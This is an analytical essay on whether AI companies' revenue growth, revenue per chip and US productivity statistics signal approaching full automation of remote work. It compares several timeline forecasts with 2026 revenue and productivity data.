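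The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) tied revenue to AI capability instead of time. It measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. The leading AI company's annualized revenue had so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the best models were gaining about 15 points a year. A chip shortage that slows AI progress therefore also slows the forecast revenue growth, and AI that speeds up AI research raises it. The forecasters expected growth to fall soon from tenfold a year, and their median estimate of the current rate was five to seven times a year.

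The forecasters then guessed how much the leading company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder, which they define as AI that the company would keep over its human software engineers if it could use only one of the two for coding. This too is a lesser milestone than full automation of remote work. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, found that the revenue method gave nearly the same date as two others, one based on the length of coding tasks AI can finish and the other on how much AI speeds up engineers. The speedup method put his median around October 2027.

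Kokotajlo was somewhat more confident because the three methods agreed. That agreement should not count for much, because the same people chose the uncertain numbers in all three, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favored numbers that fit their existing views. The AI Futures Project also notes that the method doesn't directly model profit margins or how much computing a company uses for customers, both of which affect revenue. Readers of the update added that financing deals could raise revenue without any improvement in AI abilities, and that competition could hold revenue down even as abilities improved.

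The table compares the forecasts. The last threshold is roughly what Anthropic would be earning in October 2027 if its revenue grew five to seven times a year from the $65 billion reported in July 2026, and is not the project's own figure.

| Forecast | Starting revenue | Yearly growth | Threshold | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, constant growth | Nvidia, $157 billion | 2x | $20 trillion | Full automation of remote work | 2032–2033 |
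| Erdil, slowing growth | Nvidia, $157 billion | 2x at first | $20 trillion | Full automation of remote work | about 2045–2051 |
| Greenblatt | AI companies, $20 billion | 3x | $2 trillion | Full automation of remote work | late 2029 |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | Leading AI companies, $20 billion | 4.1x | $100 trillion | AI revenue near the size of the world economy | end of 2031 |
| Larsen | Anthropic, $10 billion | 10x | $100 billion to $10 trillion | AI matters more to AI research than people do | end of 2026 to end of 2028 |
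| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Leading AI company | 5–7x | about $450–670 billion | Automated Coder | around late 2027 |

### Which assumptions matter most?

The choice of company or industry changes the date by only a few years. If growth doesn't slow, Nvidia's revenue reaches a threshold of $20 trillion in 2032. Greenblatt's series reaches it at about the same time, the AI Futures Project's series at the end of 2030, and Anthropic's revenue in spring 2029. Anthropic's date is the earliest partly because the company has been overtaking OpenAI. A company can grow by taking customers from its rivals only until it has most of them, so the whole industry's revenue is a better basis for a long extrapolation.

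The threshold matters much more, especially if growth slows. When revenue doubles every year, halving the threshold brings the date forward by one year. On Erdil's slowing path, it removes the last and longest doubling, which takes eight and a half years. With his Nvidia series and 30 percent slowdown, lowering the threshold from $20 trillion to Greenblatt's $2 trillion cuts the wait from 26 years to between six and seven.

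Starting from a more recent figure, the industry's August 2026 revenue of nearly $200 billion, leads to the same conclusion. The table assumes that revenue initially triples each year.

| | $2 trillion | $20 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Tripling continues | autumn 2028 | late 2030 |
| Growth rate falls 30% with every doubling | early 2030 | early 2041 |

This method gives a date more than five years away only if the threshold is high and growth slows markedly. If growth slows as Erdil expects but sellers capture only a tenth of the value, the method should give a date around 2030.

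The right threshold depends on how much AI companies could charge for the work. Erdil's implies that buyers would pay AI companies, or in his calculation a chipmaker, as much as they now pay people, which is unlikely because sellers would compete. If AI sold for roughly what it costs to run, full automation would bring in $2 trillion to $3 trillion a year, and Greenblatt's figure is at the bottom of that range. A commenter on *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* arrived at about $6 trillion by valuing the world's knowledge work at $35 trillion and assuming that AI creates six times as much value as it earns. Because customers take time to adopt new abilities, the commenter thought that even $1 trillion to $3 trillion with strong growth would be fairly strong evidence of AGI.

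### Is the argument circular?

Yarrow Bouchard, a critic of short timelines, objected in the same discussion to the whole method of extrapolating revenue. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $100 million in 2023 to $30 billion in 2026, a factor of 300. Two more such increases would bring it to $2.7 quadrillion in 2032, or 24 times what the world produces today. Believers in short timelines say that AGI would make such growth possible. Bouchard replied that one could use the same reasoning to predict AGI from the growth of Jersey Mike's, a sandwich chain. Its revenue grows about 15 percent a year and would exceed the size of the US economy if that trend continued for long enough.

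Bouchard's figures for the sandwich shops are wrong. At 15 percent a year, revenue of $4.2 billion grows to about $280 billion in 30 years, not the $36.7 trillion that Bouchard gives, and takes more than 60 years to pass the present size of the US economy. The logical argument still holds. If a company can earn $10 trillion only by building AGI, a forecast that it will earn $10 trillion implies that it will build AGI. Somebody who gives AGI by 2028 a 5 percent chance cannot give that revenue by 2028 a higher chance, and will see no reason to change their mind because a chart extrapolates revenue to that level.

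Past revenue growth can be observed without assuming AGI. It supports short timelines if it was more likely under the view that AGI is near than under the view that it is far. Erdil accepted this kind of evidence when he shortened his timelines after AI revenue grew faster than he had expected. Counting projected growth as evidence too would be circular.

How strongly past revenue growth suggests progress toward full automation depends on why revenue grew. A sandwich chain can grow by opening shops without getting any closer to doing its customers' jobs. One reply to Bouchard spelled out the assumption that language models become more general as they become more useful, which would make rising revenue a sign of progress toward AGI. This is plausible when customers pay for work that earlier models could not do, but much less so when they pay for more of what the models could already do, or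 when a company has won customers from a rival.

Bouchard also cited Anthropic's valuation, which was less than $1 trillion in May 2026. Investors would have paid several times as much if they had expected the company to earn $9 trillion a year by 2029, even after a large discount for risk. The bank HSBC forecast revenue of $241 billion in 2030, and the investment firm Coatue forecast $200 billion in 2031. The valuation and forecasts show that investors did not expect the trend to continue for long, but they are weaker evidence that investors were right, because AI revenue has often beaten forecasts.

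### Could lesser AI earn as much?

Even if revenue did reach one of these thresholds, AI might still be well short of full automation. Epoch AI made a rough estimate of what OpenAI's existing and near-term products could earn as an aid to human workers. Tasks that people can do remotely account for perhaps 20 percent of the world's $110 trillion in output, or $22 trillion. If AI made people 10 percent more productive at them and its sellers captured 10 percent of the gain, revenue would be:

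$22 trillion × 0.10 × 0.10 = $220 billion a year

The industry now earns nearly that much. If AI instead made remote workers 30 percent more productive and sellers kept 30 percent of the gain, revenue would reach about $2 trillion, Greenblatt's threshold for full automation, without AI completely replacing anyone. Reaching $20 trillion in the same way would require AI to double everyone's productivity and sellers to keep about 90 percent of the gain, which is hard to imagine in a competitive market.

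AI could earn $2 trillion without being close to full automation, so passing that mark would not prove much by itself. Larsen's lower limit of $100 billion is an even weaker sign of AGI. Revenue of $20 trillion would be far stronger evidence, but AI able to do all remote work might sell so cheaply that it never earned that much.

The speed of revenue growth can help distinguish these cases. Models only a little better than today's might earn trillions after ten or fifteen years, once software companies had built products around them and customers had reorganized. If revenue reached $10 trillion by 2029, there would have been little time for those changes, so a more likely explanation would be AI that firms could put to work much as they would a new employee.

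## What has AI revenue done since 2023?

OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue run rate of $2.1 billion at the start of 2024. It rose to $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and about $105 billion by August 2026, by You and Bye's count. The run rate roughly tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. At the pace of early 2026, it would have grown 7.5-fold over a full year.

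The next table splits the revenue figures by company. The Information reported the February figures, and Fortune (2026) reported the May figure. Ehsan (2026) calculated Anthropic's September figure in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*. OpenAI's first two figures are the combined total minus Anthropic's figure.

| Run rate | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | $1 billion | $5.5 billion |
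| Start of 2026 | $9 billion | $21 billion |
| End of February 2026 | $19 billion | $25 billion |
| May 2026 | $47 billion | |
| End of July to August 2026 | $65 billion | over $40 billion |
| End of September 2026 | $71 billion | $50 billion |
| End of October 2026 | $81 billion | |
| End of November 2026 | | $50 billion |

The combined total of $131 billion in autumn was a quarter higher than in August. If that pace continued for a year, revenue would grow about two and a half times, which is slower than in 2024 or 2025. But a few months are a poor basis for this estimate because growth is uneven. Anthropic added $6 billion in August and September together, then $10 billion in October.

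Anthropic's recognized revenue figures come from the prospectus for its planned stock market listing. Rijo gives $11.56 billion for the second quarter of 2026 and $16.96 billion for the third. Subtracting the second quarter from the first-half total leaves $4.73 billion for the first quarter.

| 2026 | Anthropic's recognized revenue | Increase | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | | |
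| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $6.8 billion | 144% |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $5.4 billion | 47% |

Growth slowed in both dollars and percent. Even so, four quarters of 47 percent growth would multiply revenue by 4.6. Quarterly revenue also lags behind the run rate because it adds up three months of sales. Much of the third quarter's increase over the second came from growth between May and July, before the slow weeks of late summer.

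Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blamed the weak quarter mostly on Anthropic's models losing ground to OpenAI's in practical use, and expected growth to pick up again. OpenAI's revenue did grow as fast as Anthropic's that quarter, rising nearly 50 percent to $10 billion, which The Information described as a rebound from a slower period. But OpenAI's run rate then stayed at about $50 billion for two months.

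Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier and 20 percent more than in the previous quarter. Data centers accounted for $107.6 billion. The largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of that, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Sales to smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other businesses nearly tripled in a year to $47.5 billion. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter, but that quarter has an extra week, so the forecast implies only about 4 percent more revenue per week.

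### What the headline figures hide

Anthropic's disputed practice of booking cloud sales in full probably makes only a modest difference to its revenue figures. If the 6 to 10 percent adjustment that Axios reported still applies, Anthropic's October run rate would be $73 billion to $76 billion by OpenAI's method. Its growth rate would hardly change as long as cloud partners' share of sales stays steady.

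The gap between run rate and recognized revenue can be much larger, and it is widest when growth is fastest. At the end of March 2026, Anthropic's run rate was about $30 billion, while four times its first-quarter revenue was $19 billion. At the end of September, its run rate was $71 billion, and four times its third-quarter revenue was $68 billion. The run rate therefore showed more of the spring surge than the accounts did, and showed it sooner. Ehsan notes that a single strong month can push the run rate up, because most of it is based on 28 days of usage. Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that holidays can distort the run rate, and that it may include sales to customers whom the company later finds breaking its rules. Anthropic also warns that growth in the run rate will slow, possibly sharply.

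Price cuts explain little of Anthropic's third-quarter slowdown. Adding back the $600 million that Nolan reported would raise growth from 47 percent to 52 percent, still far below the 144 percent of the previous quarter.

Revenue also leaves out what the companies spend to earn it. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was about $10.9 billion, according to GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026), because it spent about $21 billion to bring in $10 billion. Its present sales therefore depend on investors' willingness to fund losses, though it may not be selling its services below cost, since AI companies also spend heavily on training future models. Anthropic lost much less, $567 million, and would have made a profit without $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations.

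The spending is also harder to reverse than the sales, and usage-based revenue can fall as quickly as it rose. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasted Anthropic's long-term commitments with customers who are free to leave at any time.

Some of the money circulates among AI companies and their investors. Amazon and Alphabet both own large stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power, and Ehsan points out that part of their investment returns to them as cloud spending. This inflates the sales of cloud providers and chipmakers more than Anthropic's own. But Anthropic's sales may be inflated in a similar way, because a startup that resells access to Claude may be paying with its investors' money. A run rate doesn't distinguish such a sale from one to a hospital that pays out of its budget.

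### How much comes from coding?

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reached a run rate of $1 billion within six months of its launch and more than $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. That was about 13 percent of Anthropic's total run rate at the end of that month. Coding as a whole probably made up a much larger share, since programmers also use Claude through other companies' tools. An analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called Claude Code the biggest driver of the company's growth.

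Anthropic earns far less from other office workers. Employers pay under $75 a month for the average user of Claude's business version who does not use it for coding, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). That is less than $900 a year, or under 1 percent of a $100,000 salary. Anthropic would need 90 million such users to reach its October run rate, so most of its revenue presumably comes from coding and from companies that build its models into their own software.

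Most of OpenAI's revenue came from consumers until the third quarter, when business customers passed half of the total. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) attributes the shift partly to coding agents and partly to a new model and a product for office work. GameBusiness.jp reports that revenue from businesses doubled in the quarter. If it rose from about $2.5 billion to $5 billion, business customers accounted for about three quarters of OpenAI's total increase of about $3.3 billion.

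Revenue from businesses has grown fastest, and as far as outsiders can tell, much of that growth has come from programming. Programmers are unusually easy to serve because they can test whether the output works. Their spending is therefore weaker evidence about the automation of law, accounting or management than the same amount spread across all office jobs would be.

### How have the forecasts done?

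Erdil's forecast has done well by the measure he chose, Nvidia's revenue. Annualized revenue was $157 billion when he wrote and $463 billion seven quarters later. His forecast, in which growth slows by 30 percent with each doubling, implied about $450 billion.

| Forecast | Date | Forecast value | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia adds $20 billion of annualized revenue each quarter | October 2026 | $297 billion | $463 billion |
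| Nvidia slows by 30% per doubling | October 2026 | about $450 billion | $463 billion |
| Nvidia doubles every year | October 2026 | $528 billion | $463 billion |
| OpenAI and Anthropic keep growing as in 2024 | August 2026 | about $41 billion | $105 billion |
| OpenAI and Anthropic slow by 30% per doubling from their 2024 rate | August 2026 | about $28 billion | $105 billion |
| Larsen: Anthropic grows tenfold a year | End of October 2026 | $68 billion | $81 billion |
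| *AI 2027*: leading company's annualized revenue | During 2026 | $55 billion | $81 billion |

Nvidia reached that level by growing more slowly than Erdil's path during 2025 and faster during 2026, when its revenue doubled. The path implied growth of about 70 percent that year. If his rule is applied again from October 2026, with the next doubling taking a year, Nvidia would reach $20 trillion around the end of 2040. The same rule gave 2051 when he made the forecast. The weak outlook for the coming quarter might mean that the slowdown has merely started late, in which case 2040 would be too early.

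Erdil did not apply the rule to the model companies, where it would have failed badly. Their revenue in August was nearly four times what it would have been if growth had slowed gradually from its 2024 rate, and more than twice what it would have been if growth had not slowed at all. Anyone who thinks sales to AI users are a better guide than chip sales has good reason to put less weight on Erdil's slowdown.

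Anthropic's revenue run rate has so far kept up with Larsen's trend of tenfold growth a year. To reach $100 billion at the end of December, it needs to grow about 11 percent a month from October's level, and it grew 14 percent in October. But nearly all of its lead over the trend came from the first months of the year. Between May and October, the run rate grew at just under fourfold a year. If that pace continues, Anthropic will end 2027 at around $370 billion, compared with $1 trillion on Larsen's trend.

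In *AI 2027*, the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualized revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion in 2026. Anthropic passed that revenue figure between May and July, but its valuation was at most $1.02 trillion, based on the price range and basic share count that Ehsan reports. Investors in the scenario pay about 45 times annualized revenue, while Anthropic was asking for about 13 times. Anthropic therefore exceeded the scenario's revenue without persuading investors to expect the explosive growth it describes.

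AI's effect on research has also lagged behind its sales. Two of the scenario's writers graded it in early 2026 and estimated that uplift in AI software research was advancing at 17 percent of the forecast pace. Most of the shortfall came from a lower estimate of how much AI had helped researchers in early 2025, and the rise since then was similar to what they had expected. Revenue could evidently match the scenario even though they had misjudged research uplift, the most important quantity in it.

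The third quarter may not be the start of a lasting slowdown, because an earlier apparent slowdown at Anthropic did not last. Before Anthropic's surge in 2026, Epoch AI had fitted a trend of tenfold yearly growth to Anthropic's revenue and found weak signs of a drop to sevenfold after July 2025. A model with the drop fitted better by a likelihood ratio of 7 to 1. On the slower trend, Anthropic would have overtaken OpenAI in December 2026. Instead, it more than tripled its run rate in the first quarter of 2026 and overtook OpenAI that spring.

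Erdil, Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett, who debated Erdil at Epoch AI, do not appear to have published new dates in response to revenue growth in 2026. Besiroglu had said beforehand that $100 billion of revenue at OpenAI would not change his view much, and its revenue is only about half that. On the other side of the debate, the *AI 2027* forecasters lengthened their timelines after publishing it, then shortened them again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

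### Has revenue per chip risen?

Erdil's other empirical claim was that AI earned about $10,000 a year per H100 equivalent, and that this figure had not risen since ChatGPT appeared. The figure for the whole industry has probably not changed much. Industry revenue of nearly $200 billion would still be about $10,000 per H100 equivalent if the world had 20 million of them.

Nvidia's sales allow a rough count of AI chips. By Erdil's figures, Nvidia's data center chips amounted to about 4 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2024, after sales of about $100 billion that year. Interpolating between its quarterly reports suggests it has sold roughly $450 billion of data center equipment since. If the 2024 sales supplied three quarters of the 4 million, and a dollar still buys only as much computing as it did then, the total is now 17 or 18 million, which gives about $11,000 of revenue per H100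 equivalent. The true stock should be larger, because newer chips offer more computing per dollar and Google and Amazon also make AI chips, so $11,000 is probably too high.

A second estimate starts from the 80 gigawatts of AI computing that Dylan Patel's forecasts imply for the end of 2026. If an H100 and its cooling take 1.4 kilowatts, 80 gigawatts could power 57 million H100s, which works out to $3,500 in revenue per H100 a year. The two estimates are far apart, but neither suggests a large increase in revenue per H100. Erdil wrote in 2025 that he would not be surprised if it fell by the end of the decade.

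At Anthropic, however, revenue per chip has clearly gone up. Its run rate rose ninefold in the first ten months of 2026. If its computing power triples every year, it grew by a factor of 2.5 in those months, so revenue per unit of computing grew by a factor of about 3.6. The industry average can still be flat because many other companies use their chips for research, or for advertising and recommendation systems whose earnings do not count as AI revenue.

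The increase is evidence of better AI only if it did not come from somewhere else. Revenue per chip is a product of three things:

revenue per chip = share of chips serving customers × tasks per chip × price per task

Take a company with two chips, one for research and one that handles 1,000 coding tasks a year at $10 each. It earns $10,000, or $5,000 per chip. It could double that in four ways:

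- It trains a better model that can do tasks worth $20 to customers.
- It makes its software more efficient, so that the chip handles 2,000 tasks.
- It moves the research chip to serving customers.
- It charges $20 for the same tasks because its rivals have no chips to spare.

Only the better model can do work that AI could not do before. More efficient software makes existing abilities cheaper, which also matters for full automation because AI has to do the work at a competitive cost. Moving the chip out of research may even delay progress. Charging more during a shortage lets the seller capture more of the work's value without increasing that value.

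Anthropic is unlikely to have increased its revenue simply by charging more for the same work. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40 percent compared with Opus 5. A customer would then have to buy two thirds more tasks to spend the same amount, so higher revenue suggests that customers bought much more work, or more demanding work.

The chip shortage has nonetheless helped Anthropic keep its margins, because rivals who want to undercut it need the same scarce chips. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, reports that Anthropic normally books computing 12 to 18 months ahead, but third-quarter demand exceeded its expectations, so it bought expensive short-term computing. When supply catches up, competition could push revenue per chip down again even as the models keep improving.

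But a shortage cannot raise a price above what buyers think the work is worth. If customers pay Anthropic $50 million a year for the output of a megawatt of computing, they must value that output at at least that much. High revenue per chip is therefore decent evidence that the models do valuable work, but it doesn't show much about how fast they are improving.

### New abilities or wider use?

The revenue record cannot yet separate You and Bye's two sources of growth, better models (progress) and wider adoption of existing ones (diffusion), because a product that is spreading toward a fixed limit grows almost exponentially until it gets close to the limit. A common formula for such growth is:

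R(t) = K ÷ (1 + A × 5⁻ᵗ)

Here R is revenue after t years, K is the ceiling, and A is a number chosen so that revenue in autumn 2026 comes to $131 billion. The 5 makes revenue grow about fivefold a year while it is far below the ceiling. Suppose that AI with today's abilities could earn $1 trillion a year once everybody had adopted it, and that AI which keeps improving could earn $20 trillion. The formula then gives:

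| Autumn of | Actual, OpenAI and Anthropic | Ceiling of $1 trillion | Ceiling of $20 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $5 billion | $6 billion | $5 billion |
| 2025 | about $23 billion | $29 billion | $26 billion |
| 2026 | $131 billion | $131 billion | $131 billion |
| 2027 | | $430 billion | $640 billion |
| 2028 | | $790 billion | $2.8 trillion |

Both curves fit the past data about equally well, though one levels off at a twentieth of the other. Even in autumn 2027, the difference between them would be small enough for a price war or a chip shortage to hide. The lower ceiling is plausible. You and Bye estimate that if the two companies pass $300 billion by August 2027, AI will eventually be a trillion-dollar industry even if the models stop improving that month.

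If each new generation of models brought its own wave of adoption, revenue would also appear to follow a smooth exponential curve until a wave failed to arrive.

The number of Anthropic customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900 in the year to September 2026. Rijo also reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent, meaning that existing customers spent about nine times as much as a year before. Total quarterly revenue rose about twelvefold over the year. If the retention and revenue figures cover comparable customers and periods, roughly three quarters of Anthropic's revenue now comes from customers it already had a year earlier. In that case, many of the 11,900 are existing customers who now spend more, so the rise in their number shows less diffusion than it seems to.

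This counts against the simplest kind of diffusion, in which a company grows mainly by signing up new customers. It does not rule out diffusion altogether, because a technology also spreads inside firms. A bank might spend nine times as much because a new model can handle whole software projects instead of single functions, or because the bank gave the old tool to 450 programmers after a successful trial with 50. Anthropic's revenue from the bank would be the same in both cases.

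## How much of AI's effect appears in productivity statistics?

Productivity statistics measure what AI's customers produce, so they should pick up much of the value that AI revenue misses. US labor productivity grew at an annualized rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the fastest growth since the third quarter of 2020. The figure covers nonfarm businesses, which excludes government, nonprofits and households. These businesses' output grew at the same rate, with no increase in hours worked.

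The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated third-quarter productivity growth at 3.6 percent. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, links the upward revision to a revision of GDP growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent. Quarterly figures vary widely, so growth over a full year is more informative. Productivity grew 2.4 percent over the year, up from the first estimate of 2.1 percent in the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

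| Period | Labor productivity growth per year |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

Productivity is growing much faster than in the 2010s but only slightly faster than its postwar average. Output per hour is about 5 percent higher than it would be if it had grown at its 2010s pace since 2019.

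AI probably did not start the acceleration in productivity. Chad Syverson, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington research organization, dates it to mid-2022, before ChatGPT existed and while AI investment was still small. Americans were also changing jobs and starting businesses at an unusual rate around then. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), likewise finds that most of the pickup predates generative AI. Syverson adds that AI could be contributing now, and that this becomes more plausible the longer the acceleration lasts.

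### Why has total factor productivity barely moved?

The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a quarterly estimate of total factor productivity (TFP) that also corrects for how hard firms work their staff and equipment. If a bookkeeping firm's staff skip breaks and answer clients faster during a busy month, the firm produces more in the same recorded hours, so ordinary TFP rises even though the firm's technology hasn't changed. The correction, called a utilization adjustment, tries to remove such gains. It is itself an estimate, because nobody observes effort directly.

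The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* shows that TFP rose 1.1 percent over the year to mid-2026, but fell 0.42 percent after adjusting for how hard workers and equipment were used. Labor productivity in the same data grew about 2.0 percent. Harder use of workers and equipment contributed 1.5 points of that growth, and more capital per hour and a more skilled workforce together added about 0.9, while the fall in adjusted TFP subtracted 0.4.

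One bad year could be noise, but Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, found only a small improvement over a longer period.

| Growth per year | 1996–2004 | 2005–2022 | 2023 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor productivity | 3.3% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Adjusted TFP | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Capital, utilization and skills | 1.3 points | 1.0 point | 1.8 points |

Labor productivity growth rose by one percentage point after 2022, but adjusted total factor productivity (TFP) accounts for only a fifth of the increase. During the internet boom, adjusted TFP accounted for most of the growth.

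The San Francisco series does not yet include the strong third quarter. Putting the official output and hours figures into the TFP formula gives growth a little above 3.5 percent for that quarter, annualized and before any utilization adjustment. But the quarter it would replace in the four-quarter comparison, the third quarter of 2025, also had TFP growth of 3.5 percent, so growth over four quarters would stay close to 1.1 percent.

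Capital deepening, a rise in capital per hour worked, explains part of the gap between labor productivity and TFP. Official data through 2025 show no surge in total capital, despite spending on data centers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that capital input grew 2.7 percent in both 2024 and 2025, compared with 2.4 percent a year from 2007 to 2019. Data centers are expensive, but total capital also includes offices, factories, vehicles and software. Capital per hour also rises when firms use fewer hours, and hours fell slightly in 2024. The 2025 figure is preliminary and based on six broad types of capital instead of the usual ninety, so a later revision could show more of the data center boom.

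Data centers can affect measured productivity before they serve any customers. Construction counts as output when the work is done, and the extra demand can make other firms busier. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites an estimate by the Harvard economist Jason Furman that data centers and related investment supplied roughly 90 percent of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025. That share may overstate the boom's effect on GDP, because imported chips count as investment but GDP subtracts imports. In November 2026, Philip Jefferson, the vice chair of the Federal Reserve, still described AI mainly as a source of demand and expected productivity gains only "in the future," according to Schneider (2026), *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*.

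### Are firms automating work or letting spare workers go?

Philip Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), thinks the slowdown in hours worked accounts for the whole acceleration in productivity. In *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, he calculates that growth in labor input slowed by about 1.3 percentage points a year compared with 2013 to 2019, while output grew about as fast as before. During the internet boom, by contrast, output growth rose from about 3 percent a year to 5. Luck finds the present episode more like the recovery after the 2009 recession, when firms raised output per hour by employing fewer people.

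If AI were replacing workers, hours would also grow more slowly. Luck's alternative explanation is that many firms kept more staff than they needed in 2020 and 2021, because they expected demand to recover sooner than it did, and later let the extra workers go. A shop that needs eight clerks but keeps ten will raise its output per hour by 25 percent when the extra two leave, without any new technology. In Luck's data, the industries that had kept the most surplus workers later cut hours the most.

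This explanation is plausible for 2023 and 2024, but it should weaken with time because a firm can let its surplus workers go only once. If productivity is still growing at 2.4 percent in 2027, surplus workers from 2021 will explain very little of that growth.

Tighter immigration rules may also have raised measured productivity. The Economist points out that they removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per worker is relatively low. That raises the national average even if the remaining workers become no more productive.

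### The optimistic reading, and what revisions can change

Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, argued in early 2026 that AI's gains had begun to appear in the statistics. He estimated that US productivity grew about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly twice its average over the previous decade, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*. He based the estimate on a downward revision of about 403,000 jobs and fourth-quarter GDP growth of 3.7 percent. He thought firms had finished much of the reorganization that initially holds down measured productivity and were entering a "harvest phase."

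The official figures were less favorable. The government's first estimate of fourth-quarter GDP growth was 1.4 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put productivity growth for 2025 at 2.2 percent, slightly above The Economist's estimate of 1.9 percent but down from 3.0 percent in 2024. Total factor productivity growth also slowed, from 1.5 percent to 0.8 percent. Brynjolfsson, who co-founded Workhelix, a company that helps businesses adopt AI, acknowledged that the data were noisy and that confirming a trend would take several more quarters.

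The 1990s offer better support for his view. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate the probability that the economy is in a long spell of fast rather than slow productivity growth. With data through the end of 2025, that probability was 57 percent based on labor productivity and 21 percent based on adjusted TFP. The paper also runs the model on data ending in 1997, when the internet boom was already under way. The estimates were still uncertain, and labor productivity again pointed more strongly to a fast spell than TFP did. Weak TFP in 2026 is therefore a poor reason to rule out a boom that has recently begun.

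Economists in 1997 knew even less than this exercise suggests, because the researchers used figures that statisticians have since revised, sometimes by a lot. Until 1999, for example, the US accounts did not treat software purchases as investment (Highfill and Samuels, 2026, *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*). A similar change in how statisticians count AI could alter the record of the 2020s, though nobody can say by how much.

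### Does the falling labor share point to automation?

Workers received 52.7 percent of nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026, the smallest share since the series began in 1947. Erdil's 60 percent is an approximate figure for the whole economy. The labor share should fall if AI were replacing workers on a large scale, but many other things can also lower it.

If firms' prices rose about as fast as consumer prices last year, the labor share would have fallen even if productivity had grown only 1.5 percent, as in the 2010s. The labor share falls when firms' prices rise faster than their labor costs per unit of output. Hourly pay rose 4.2 percent over the year and productivity 2.4 percent, so labor costs per unit rose 1.8 percent, while consumer prices rose about 3.5 percent. With productivity growth of 1.5 percent, labor costs per unit would have risen 2.7 percent, still less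 than consumer prices.

Li reports that energy and goods prices pushed up inflation in 2026. Such price increases can raise profits without changing how anyone works. Profit per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose 18.7 percent over the year. The AI boom can also lower the US labor share without replacing any workers, by generating enormous profits at chipmakers with relatively few employees. The labor share has been drifting down since around 2000, long before generative AI.

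Full automation of remote work would have a much larger effect. If it eliminated the 46 percent of US wages that come from remote jobs, and the displaced workers found no other paid work, the labor share would fall by about 24 percentage points.

### Did industries that use more AI speed up?

National productivity figures reflect the effects of AI together with everything else that happened to the economy. In March 2026, Goldman Sachs found no meaningful economy-wide relationship between AI and productivity (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*). Comparing industries makes AI's effect easier to isolate, because an inflation shock or a recession affects all of them to some extent, while some use far more AI than others.

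In August 2026, Syverson compared each sector's contribution to national productivity growth in 2019–25 with its contribution in 2007–19. A sector's contribution is its productivity growth multiplied by its share of all hours worked, so a sector with 2 percent growth and 5 percent of hours contributes 0.1 percentage points. He then checked whether the contribution had increased more in sectors where more firms used AI, according to a 2025 Census Bureau survey that he weighted by employment.

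Productivity had accelerated more in sectors that used more AI, but the correlation was weak enough that chance could explain it. This was mainly because retail productivity accelerated sharply although few retailers used AI. Without retail, the correlation was more than twice as strong and considerably less likely to be due to chance, but Syverson warned that dropping an inconvenient sector makes the result statistically fragile. His later period also begins three years before ChatGPT, so some of the sectors that now use the most AI may have sped up for reasons that predate it.

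Other researchers used different periods and measures of AI use:

| Test | Measure of AI use | Period compared with earlier years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syverson | Share of firms using AI in 2025 | 2019–25 | Positive, but could be chance |
| Li | Census survey of AI adoption | 2024–25 | No general pattern |
| Highfill and Samuels | Top quarter of sectors by AI use in 2022 | 2022–23 | TFP growth about 2 points a year higher |
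| Highfill and Samuels, alternative | Top quarter by AI use in 2018 | 2022–23 | About 1 point higher, but could be chance |
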